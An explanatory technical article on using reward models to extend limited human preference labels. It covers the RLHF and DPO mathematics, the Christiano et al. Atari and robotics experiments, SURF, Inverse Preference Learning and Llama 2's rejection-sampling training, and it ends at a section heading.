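# Reward models as a way to extend scarce human preference labels

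## What a reward model does with a limited set of human comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that estimates how much people would like the response. Language model developers train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training pushes the network to give the picked response the higher score. The developers then use the scores to train the language model, which is called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

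Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, but a trained reward model can quickly and cheaply score any number of responses, including responses to prompts that no person has judged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed a simpler method, DPO, that drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the compared pairs. In its basic form, DPO uses only the pairs that people labeled. A team with few human labels can therefore train the policy on them directly, or train a reward model on them and use it to label more data. Below, a human label is one judgment by a person of which of two responses is better, and a machine label is a score or preference that a trained model assigns.

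### Collecting and paying for human labels

Annotators usually see two responses side by side and mark their preference on a scale. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that forces a choice because it has no midpoint. Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which response won. They also want both responses to come from the policy they are about to train, or from a closely related model, because models phrase things differently and comparisons between unrelated models' responses are less useful. Human labels therefore become less useful as the policy changes. Companies that buy labels from vendors receive them in weekly batches, and a smaller contract, in Lambert's example, runs for six weeks and costs around 500,000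 dollars.

The price of a preference label varies widely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (September 2026 edition) puts one human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and one preference from an AI model at under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per human comparison, based on the cost of an earlier crowdworker project and counting only annotators' pay. Its synthetic pairs cost 1.0 cents each for general helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization, including generating the text and having a large language model judge it, so a human label costs roughly 70 to 150 times as much. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, gives a lower range of 10 to 70 cents per human-labeled pair. A dollar per human label seems a fair planning figure for ordinary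 chat, but hard material can cost far more.

The spread makes sense given how long the work takes. Annotators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute for a plain preference judgment. A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), which used deliberately difficult queries and long responses. A thousand comparisons would take about 16 hours at the faster pace and 116 at the slower one.

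People also disagree with each other and with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 68.0% of 75 cases, with a rate of 73.9% where the original preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The sample is small, but other work has found roughly similar levels of agreement. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people judge the same pairs of summaries, the judges agreed 65% of the time on two systems of similar quality and 87% of the time when one system was plainly worse.

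The number of training pairs can be smaller or larger than the number of human comparisons. MultiPref, a public dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has 10,461 response pairs with four annotations each, so a majority vote reduces 41,844 human labels to 10,461 labeled pairs. In the text-span study, annotators also marked passages they disliked, and each marked passage led to a synthetic pair. A session of 455 seconds yielded 10.4 training pairs on average, of which one was an ordinary human comparison.

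### From comparisons to a score

To turn choices into numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying reward $r(x,y)$ and that a choice between two responses depends only on their rewards. If those are $r_1$ and $r_2$, a person prefers the first response with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

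where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model thus has room for inconsistent annotators. Someone who picks the better response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will repeat an earlier choice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, which happens to be the retest figure above. An 80% choice corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.4.

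Training a reward model means finding the function $r_\phi$ that makes the observed choices most likely. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each labeled pair in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top that outputs the score. It starts with what the language model already encodes about text, so the human labels only have to train it to use that information to judge quality. This is the main reason to hope that a few thousand comparisons might be enough to train a model that can score responses far outside the labeled set.

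The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt does not change the loss. The scores therefore rank responses within a prompt, but the training data does not determine whether a response scored 0.7 on one prompt is better than a response scored 0.6 on another.

### From the score to a policy, and from there to DPO

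With a reward model in hand, the standard RLHF objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses, and the constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for text resembling its training data, and a policy that moves too far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ can get high scores with bad responses. Developers usually optimize this objective with proximal policy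 optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that alternates between sampling responses and adjusting the policy toward those with higher scores.

The objective contains no human labels. The prompts $x$ can be any prompts, the policy generates the responses, and the reward model scores them.

DPO starts from the same objective and removes the sampling. For any reward $r$, the objective has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ and collecting terms turns the maximization into minimizing the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

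$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. In words, it is the reference policy with high-reward responses made exponentially more likely. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it runs over every possible text. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward, however, gives

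$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is exactly the sort of per-prompt constant that the Bradley-Terry model ignores, and it cancels on substitution into the difference $r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the likelihood of the human choices as before yields the DPO loss. For one labeled pair it is

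$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \quad\text{where}\quad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

and training minimizes its average over all the labeled pairs.

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability while halving the loser's, the implicit rewards move apart by $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.14$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers the winner rises from 50% to about 53%.

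Every term in the DPO loss comes from a labeled pair. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert writes the loss as a few lines of code whose inputs are four log-probabilities (the preferred and rejected responses, each under the policy and the reference policy) and the constant $\beta$. The loss can't use a third response or a prompt without a label. A thousand labeled pairs make a thousand terms, and running through them again adds no new ones. The pairs also contribute less as training goes on, because the gradient weights each one by $\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$, which approaches zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

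Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO's implicit reward can represent any reward function up to the per-prompt constant, so what DPO learns need not be narrower than what a reward model learns. A DPO-trained policy can also score a response it has never been trained on by comparing two probabilities, but basic DPO doesn't use this ability.

### What the reward model can label

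A reward model can most easily extend human comparisons to new responses to the same prompts. After people have compared two responses to a prompt, the policy can generate fifty more for the reward model to score. These are usually fairly close to the reward model's training data, which already includes that prompt and a human judgment of two responses to it. However, this doesn't increase the number of prompts.

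A developer may also have existing samples that no one has labeled, such as old model outputs or recorded behavior that the annotation budget didn't cover. The developer can score these with the reward model without generating new samples. But they may be out of date, because they come from whatever policy was in use at the time.

A reward model extends the human labels furthest when it scores responses to new prompts. Prompts are easier to collect than human judgments, and a wide set of them exposes the policy to topics that the human comparisons did not cover. The reward model then has to generalize to new prompts as well as new responses, which makes its errors harder to predict.

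The reward model's labels have three main uses. In reinforcement learning, the score of each sampled response is used to update the policy, which then produces new responses to score, so labeling continues for as long as training does. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is cruder. Developers sample several responses per prompt (10 to 30 or more in successful implementations, according to Lambert), keep the highest-scoring ones, and use them for supervised training as if a person had written them. Developers can instead pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one to the same prompt and use the two as a synthetic preference pair for DPO. These pairs retain information about what to avoid, which rejection sampling discards.

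The per-prompt constant matters again in rejection sampling when responses are ranked across prompts. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Choosing the best response to each prompt gives one training example per prompt, while choosing the five highest-scoring responses overall gives two for the third prompt and none for the fifth. The overall ranking would make sense if scores were comparable across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee this.

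A numerical example helps to distinguish human labels from machine labels. Suppose people make 1,000 comparisons, and the developer has another 10,000 prompts for which nobody has compared responses.

| Step | Product | Human judgments so far |
|---|---|---|
| People compare 1,000 pairs of responses | 1,000 labeled pairs | 1,000 |
| The developer trains a reward model on them | a scoring function | 1,000 |
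| The policy writes 8 responses to each of 10,000 new prompts | 80,000 unlabeled responses | 1,000 |
| The reward model scores them all | 80,000 machine labels | 1,000 |
| The developer pairs the best with the worst for each prompt | 10,000 synthetic preference pairs | 1,000 |

The machine label counts are close to arbitrary. Sampling 16 responses per prompt would double the scores to 160,000. Using all 28 possible pairs among eight responses, instead of one, would give 280,000 synthetic pairs. The right-hand column would stay the same, and all of the machine labels would still derive from the same 1,000 judgments. The number of labels is a poor guide to their value. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to its seed set barely improved the resulting reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily.

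At the prices in *Human or Synthetic?*, the 1,000 human labels cost 1,300 to 1,550 dollars. Having people label the other 10,000 pairs would add 13,000 to 15,500 dollars, while 10,000 synthetic pairs cost 100 to 200 dollars. Sampling eight responses per prompt could raise the synthetic cost, but it would have to rise enormously to affect the comparison.

Labels from a reward model are cheaper than human labels, but they have a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, and that synthetic data is the reverse. An annotator who misreads one pair spoils one label, whereas a reward model that has learned to favor long responses will apply that bias to all 80,000, and a policy trained on them will learn it too.

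### Two meanings of gain

Saying that a reward model "helps" can mean that it produces a better policy from the same human labels. Researchers can test this by training one policy on 1,000 human labels alone and another on those labels plus the reward model's labels, then having a judge compare the two policies' responses. The usual result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that one policy wins.

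Extending human labels can also mean reaching the same quality with fewer of them. The natural measure is the label saving, which is the number of human labels the comparison method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the tested method needs. If offline DPO (DPO on a fixed set of already labeled pairs) needs 4,000 human labels to reach a quality level that the reward-model route reaches with 1,000, the label saving is 4.

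Win rate and label saving can give very different impressions of the same experiment. Suppose that offline DPO gains two points of win rate each time its human labels double, and that the reward-model route is four points ahead at 1,000 labels. DPO needs two doublings to catch up, so the label saving is 4. If each doubling added only one point, the same lead would be a label saving of 16. Learning curves in preference training are often this flat, so a large label saving may come with an improvement that users would barely notice. If the baseline levels off before catching up, the saving has no finite value. Win rate is the relevant measure for a team that has already spent its annotation budget, and label saving is the relevant one for a team about to sign an annotation contract.

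DPO's loss works equally well on machine-labeled pairs, because it requires only a winner and a loser. One of the first DPO experiments used no human labels. Rafailov and colleagues had a sentiment classifier pick the winners for a task of continuing movie reviews in a positive tone. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO-style training today are synthetic. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) separates offline from online learning in its classification of DPO methods. Online DPO applies the same loss to pairs that the current policy has just generated and that some labeler, usually a model, ranks during or between rounds of training.

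Comparisons between "RLHF" and "DPO" therefore often vary the loss, the source of the labels, the prompts and the age of the responses all at once. For example, in the original DPO paper's experiment on summarizing forum posts, the PPO baseline used a reward model and extra unlabeled prompts, while DPO used only the labeled pairs. GPT-4, acting as the judge, still preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones more often than PPO's, 61% of the time versus 57%. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. So access to more prompts does not guarantee a better policy. But PPO is hard to tune, and Lambert cites several later comparisons, some with controlled data, in which reinforcement learning performed slightly better than DPO.

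A cleaner experiment keeps the loss fixed and varies the pairs, for example by running DPO once on the 1,000 human-labeled pairs and once on those pairs plus the 10,000 synthetic ones. Any difference then comes from the added data. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues raised a version of this question and left it open, asking whether a DPO policy could make good use of unlabeled prompts by labeling its own responses to them.

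## Atari games and simulated robots learned from a few thousand comparisons

Researchers used reward models to extend human comparisons in video games and simulated robotics years before chatbots became popular. In these tasks, the policy, often called an agent, repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. It needs millions of these steps to perform well, which is too many for people to judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge a small part of the agent's behavior and used those judgments to train a reward model that scored all of it.

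### Comparing clips

An annotator watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one or calls a tie. If the annotator can't compare them, the software discards the comparison. The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, far less time than people need to compare two pieces of text.

The reward model scores single steps, although people only judge whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards $\hat r$ over each clip and apply the Bradley-Terry model to the totals. For clips $c_1$ and $c_2$, with observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ at step $t$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

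$$\hat P[c_1 \succ c_2] = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in c_1}\hat r(o_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in c_2}\hat r(o_t,a_t)\Big).$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" accounts for human error by assuming that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted chance that a person prefers a given clip never goes above 95%. Without this adjustment, one accidental wrong answer on an obvious pair could badly distort the scores.

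The two clips usually start from different situations, whereas language annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Comparisons within a single prompt don't change if a constant is added to all of that prompt's scores, so language scores are hard to compare across prompts. The clip comparisons avoid this problem because they link scores from different situations.

Three processes run at the same time. As the agent acts, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the predicted reward. The software picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and sends them to annotators. The reward model keeps training on the annotators' comparisons. Labeling begins with clips of an untrained agent and continues throughout training at a decreasing rate.

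The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the final reward is the average of their normalized outputs. To choose which pairs to show people, the software draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and picks the ones on which the three networks disagree most. Disagreement is a crude measure of uncertainty, and on some tasks this method did worse than picking pairs at random. Google DeepMind has since tested using uncertainty to choose comparisons for language models.

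### How far the human labels went

For each of seven Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons, and the agent trained for 50 million steps. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so the annotators saw at most 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. The reward model scored every step, about 9,000 for each comparison. At 15 steps per second, 50 million steps are about 930 hours of play, while the annotators worked for around five hours.

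The simulated robots needed fewer labels than the Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each comparison involves two clips of 15 to 60 steps, so 700 comparisons cover 21,000 to 84,000 steps.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the tasks with simulated labels, which a program assigns by checking which clip earned more of the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the robotics task. The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, on which human labels worked clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful intermediate goal. With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward.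 The researchers suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behavior that usually leads to reward later.

Atari was harder:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to training on the true reward |
| Seaquest | Simulated labels got near the true-reward result, but more slowly |
| Qbert | Simulated labels got near the true-reward result, but with human labels the agent never beat the first level |
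| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Simulated labels produced substantial learning but never matched the true reward |
| Enduro | Human labels beat training on the true reward |

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Training may have failed on Qbert because clips of a second or two from that game are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent acting at random seldom passes another car, so the true reward gives it little to learn from, but people rewarded any progress toward passing.

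The results from human feedback are weaker evidence than those from simulated feedback, because each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the simulated-feedback curves average three or five runs. One of the researchers also labeled the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks.

The method could also teach behavior for which no reward function existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. According to OpenAI's post *learning from human preferences*, it trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience. The compared clips add up to at most 45 minutes, or roughly 1% of that experience.

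Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 Atari labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each, while the computing for one run cost about 25 dollars. They concluded that reducing the number of human labels further would bring diminishing returns. For a language model developer who pays a dollar per comparison, the same number of labels would cost 5,000 dollars.

One of their ablations (tests that remove a single component) is more relevant to language models. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, the agent often did badly. As its behavior changed, it reached situations the labeled clips did not cover, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. So the 9,000 machine-scored steps per human label depended on fresh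 human labels, which a team with a fixed set of comparisons does not have.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much the reward model improved on using the comparisons directly, because no agent trained on the comparisons without a reward model. It does show that a few thousand judgments can guide tens of millions of steps. Comparisons alone aren't enough for some games that require a lot of exploration, such as Montezuma's Revenge, so *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) added expert demonstrations.

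### Training the reward model on its own labels

In the 2017 experiment, machine labels trained the agent, while the reward model learned only from people's comparisons. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trains the reward model on machine labels too. It builds on PEBBLE, an algorithm that stores the agent's past behavior and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes. Any two stored clips make an unlabeled pair, so collecting these pairs takes no extra work.

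For an unlabeled pair $(u_0,u_1)$, the current reward model predicts which clip the teacher would prefer. The predicted winner becomes the machine label $\hat y$, and SURF uses the label only if the predicted probability of that winner, $p$, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Park and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(c_0,c_1,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(p>\tau)\;\ell(u_0,u_1,\hat y)\big],$$

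where $\ell$ is the usual reward model loss for one pair, $y$ is the teacher's label for the labeled pair $(c_0,c_1)$, and $\mathbf{1}(p>\tau)$ is 1 for confident predictions and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. SURF draws 10 unlabeled pairs for every labeled one when the label budget is at least 1,000, and 100 when it is smaller. With 400 labels, that makes 40,000 candidate pairs before the filter.

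Each machine label has a very small effect on the model, because the model already agrees with it. A pair that just passes the filter has a predicted probability of 0.99, which corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the two clips' total rewards under the Bradley-Terry formula. As in DPO, pairs that the model already ranks confidently contribute little to training, so this pair gets a weight of 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a pair on which the model is undecided. The label mostly makes the model more confident in the ranking it already favors.

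SURF also uses temporal cropping to get more out of these pairs. It shortens each 60-step clip to a random stretch of 45 to 55 steps and keeps the original label, assuming that a person would still prefer the same clip. For unlabeled pairs, the reward model predicts a label from the full clips and trains on the cropped ones, which pushes it to score slightly different versions of the same behavior consistently.

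SURF's gains were large when the number of labels was held fixed. On Window Open, a robot-arm task, SURF with 400 labels performed as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE with 400 was far behind. PEBBLE needed 2,500 labels to reach that level, about six times as many. But that figure comes from the earlier PEBBLE paper, and the saving reflects cropping as well as machine labels. In an ablation on a walking task with 100 labels, machine labels alone improved PEBBLE significantly, and adding cropping improved it further. In tests on the same task with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels, SURF gained the most at 50 and 100.

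PEBBLE already uses a reward model to score every stored step, so these gains add to the usual benefit of having one. They were measured with a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes. Real annotators are inconsistent, so a reward model that predicted their choices accurately would seldom reach the 99% confidence that SURF's filter requires. With the error model that Christiano and colleagues used, which caps confidence at 95%, no pair would pass. SURF could apply the threshold before adjusting for human error, but it remains uncertain how many labels it would save with real people.

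### Recovering the reward from a Q-function

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, drop the reward network altogether. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterward. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$, then $Q(s,a)$ equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of $V(s')$. Rearranging gives

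$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function and vice versa, so a separate reward network is redundant in principle. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) expresses the reward in terms of the Q-function, substitutes that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, and trains the Q-function directly on the comparisons. It alternates this training with updates to the value function $V$, so that the Q-function moves toward that of the best policy for the implied reward.

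IPL's loss also penalizes the square of the implied reward. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged but shifts the Q-function, so without the penalty the Q-function's values can grow without limit. Removing the penalty lowered the score on one hopping task from 74 to 10.

IPL does use unlabeled data. Besides the labeled clips, it takes a fixed set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, with no reward or preference attached. These can't enter the preference loss, but they enter training in three other places:

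- The value function trains on labeled and unlabeled transitions together, which Hejna and Sadigh found to work better. It needs only the Q-function's estimates for the recorded actions. Since $V(s')$ appears in the implied reward, this also affects how the Q-function fits the comparisons.
- The penalty on large rewards covers both sets, so the implied reward stays moderate in states that no labeled clip contains.
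- The policy learns by imitating recorded actions from both sets, with each action weighted by $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$, where the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favor better actions. An action that looks better than average for its state gets a large weight even if no one compared a clip that included it.

The last of these weights is effectively a machine label. IPL thus shows that an agent can benefit from unlabeled data without a separate reward model, but it still needs a trained function, in this case the Q-function, to score that data.

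Hejna and Sadigh compared IPL with an explicit reward network, using the same human labels and unlabeled data for both. The reward network learned from the comparisons and scored the recorded transitions, and then the same reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy. The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task and source of the recorded data | Human labels | Reward network | IPL |
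|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, replayed training data | 500 | 70.2 | 73.6 |
| Hopper, medium and expert agents | 100 | 103.0 | 74.5 |
| Walker, replayed training data | 500 | 68.8 | 59.9 |
| Walker, medium and expert agents | 100 | 109.1 | 108.5 |
| Lifting a cube, skilled people | 100 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Lifting a cube, people of mixed skill | 500 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| Moving a can, skilled people | 100 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
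| Moving a can, people of mixed skill | 500 | 53.6 | 57.6 |

Hejna and Sadigh count IPL as equal or better on six of the eight tasks, which is fair given how much the runs varied. But the reward network has the higher average, 83.7 against 79.2, mostly because of one Hopper task. IPL's results varied less from run to run. IPL also avoids having to decide when to stop training a reward network, which usually takes a held-out set of comparisons and is therefore a problem when labels are scarce.

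A second experiment used simulated labels on five robot-arm tasks and gave both methods only the transitions in the labeled clips. Averaged over the tasks, the reward network scored higher with 500 labels (44.0 against 40.7), and IPL scored higher with 4,000 (62.6 against 60.3). The gap was widest with 2,000 labels, where IPL led by 55.1 to 46.3, largely because the reward network did badly on two tasks. Results varied too much between runs to conclude with confidence that explicit reward models are more useful when labels are scarce.

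Close scores may also be due more to the tasks than to the methods. *LEASE* (2024), which tests how control performance depends on the number of preference labels, attributes some of its results to tasks in which the accuracy of the reward function has little effect on performance. On such a task, a good reward model and a mediocre one would lead to similar scores.

The IPL result only partly carries over to DPO. Hejna and Sadigh show that DPO is the special case of IPL in which an episode consists of a single action, the whole response. A response has no next state, so the term $\gamma V(s')$ disappears and the implied reward is just $Q$. Unlabeled transitions therefore cannot influence the reward through the value of later states. Unlabeled responses can still influence it if they are weighted by their estimated quality, but basic DPO leaves this weighting out.

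### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers working on control have still not settled whether to keep the reward model. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) divides methods for learning from recorded data into those that use a reward model and those that don't.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out a weakness in existing reward-free methods. Recorded clips often come from agents of very different skill, and luck can bring a poor agent to a good state or make a good agent fail. A method that assumes an optimal policy produced every clip will mistake differences in skill for randomness in the environment, and can learn the wrong preference. The researchers instead record which policy produced each clip and include that in the loss, which improved results on robot-arm tasks. Developers who reuse old clips would therefore need to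 track their source.

*VLP* (2025) takes its machine labels from a different source, a preference model trained on video and language together, and uses them to train several control methods. At 100 labels per task, two methods, one with a reward network and one without, did about as well with these labels as with labels computed from the true reward, and sometimes better. Machine labels can evidently also help a method that has no reward network, as long as another model supplies them.

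Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from only ten labeled pairs, with simulated labels. A reward model trained on ten pairs would be unreliable on new clips, so they produce the machine labels by matching unlabeled clips to labeled ones. They convert each clip into a list of numbers with a video model pretrained on large collections of human activity, then choose the matches that minimize the total distance between matched clips. If one clip of an unlabeled pair resembles a past winner and the other resembles the clip it beat, they label the first the winner. After dropping pairs with weak matches, they train a reward model on the rest and use it to score all the recorded data. The full set has 10,000 pairs for locomotion tasks and 50,000 for robot-arm tasks, or 1,000 to 5,000 for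 each original label.

Luu and colleagues report that, when labels were limited, this method outperformed earlier methods for learning from recorded data. But much of its information about which behaviors are alike comes from the pretrained video model rather than the ten labels.

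## Llama 2: fine-tuning on the best of many sampled responses

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the reward model's scores only to decide which responses the policy learns to imitate, whereas the reward model in the Atari experiments scored every step the agent took. Meta built Llama 2-Chat, the chat version of its Llama 2 language models, largely this way, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Meta had plenty of human labels. A team with far fewer could follow the same steps, but experiments at OpenAI suggest it would have to stop selecting responses much sooner.

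### Comparisons and reward models

Meta first fine-tuned Llama 2 on 27,540 examples of prompts and good answers. Its researchers compared 180 human-written answers with the model's and found that the model's were often just as good, so they put more of the annotation effort into comparing answers. They argue that a model that imitates human answers is limited by the skill of the best writers, but people can recognize a better answer than they could write.

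For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model, and picked the one they preferred. The annotator also rated how strong the preference was on a four-level scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in weekly batches, some judged for helpfulness and some for safety. It also used about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, which it had started with before its own labels arrived.

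Helpfulness and safety can conflict, for example when a user asks for something dangerous, so Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Unlike most developers, Meta put the strength of each preference into the loss, which for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences, so the reward model has to score a clearly preferred response well above the rejected one. Adding the margin improved accuracy mainly on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

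The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on held-out comparisons of its own kind.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Even with over a million comparisons, the reward models' accuracy was close to chance when two responses were similar in quality. The models could usually separate a good response from a bad one, but they were not very reliable at picking the best of several good ones.

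### Five rounds of training

Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, it sampled K responses per prompt from the latest model, scored them with the best reward model it had at the time, and fine-tuned on the top-scoring response. *Llama 2* leaves K as a variable in its description of the method and plots rewards for 1 to 100 samples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a typical K of 10 to 30 for Llama 3.

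Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated samples. Meta trained the smaller models on the large model's highest-scoring responses, so a single round of scoring provided training data for several models.

Up to V3, each round used only samples from the round before. V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, so Meta mixed in top samples from all previous rounds. Meta reports that this helped considerably but gives no figures. Selection also needs varied candidates, so Meta had to keep adjusting the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. For one RLHF-trained version, the best of 10 to 100 samples scored highest at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3.

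Through V4, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning. After that, it also ran PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on the model that rejection sampling had produced. Rejection sampling draws all of a round's candidates from the model as it stood at the start of the round, whereas PPO takes one response per prompt and updates the model as it goes, so later responses come from an improved model. Meta ran PPO for 200 to 400 steps with 512 responses per step, so the reward models scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses per run. The safety model provided the score if the prompt was a known safety risk or the response looked unsafe, and the helpfulness model provided it otherwise.

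Human evaluators compared the finished 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, so the whole pipeline produced a competitive chatbot for its time. The result doesn't measure how much the reward models added, because Meta did not train a policy directly on the same 1.4 million comparisons.

### Why Meta kept collecting comparisons

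As in the Atari experiments, a reward model trained only on early comparisons could quickly lose accuracy as the policy changed. Before each new round, Meta therefore had annotators compare responses from the latest versions of the policy and retrained the reward models on the larger dataset. The same loss of accuracy motivates D2PO, described below.

Meta also used the new comparisons to check for regressions without collecting extra labels, by showing annotators responses from both the new model and the previous one. To check whether the policy was learning to exploit the main reward models, it scored its models with a separate reward model trained on public data. The separate model's scores had not diverged from the main ones, and Meta suspects that the regular updates were the reason. Reward model accuracy was still rising with more data when the project ended, so more human labels could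 still help even after 1.4 million comparisons.

### What the best of N samples buys

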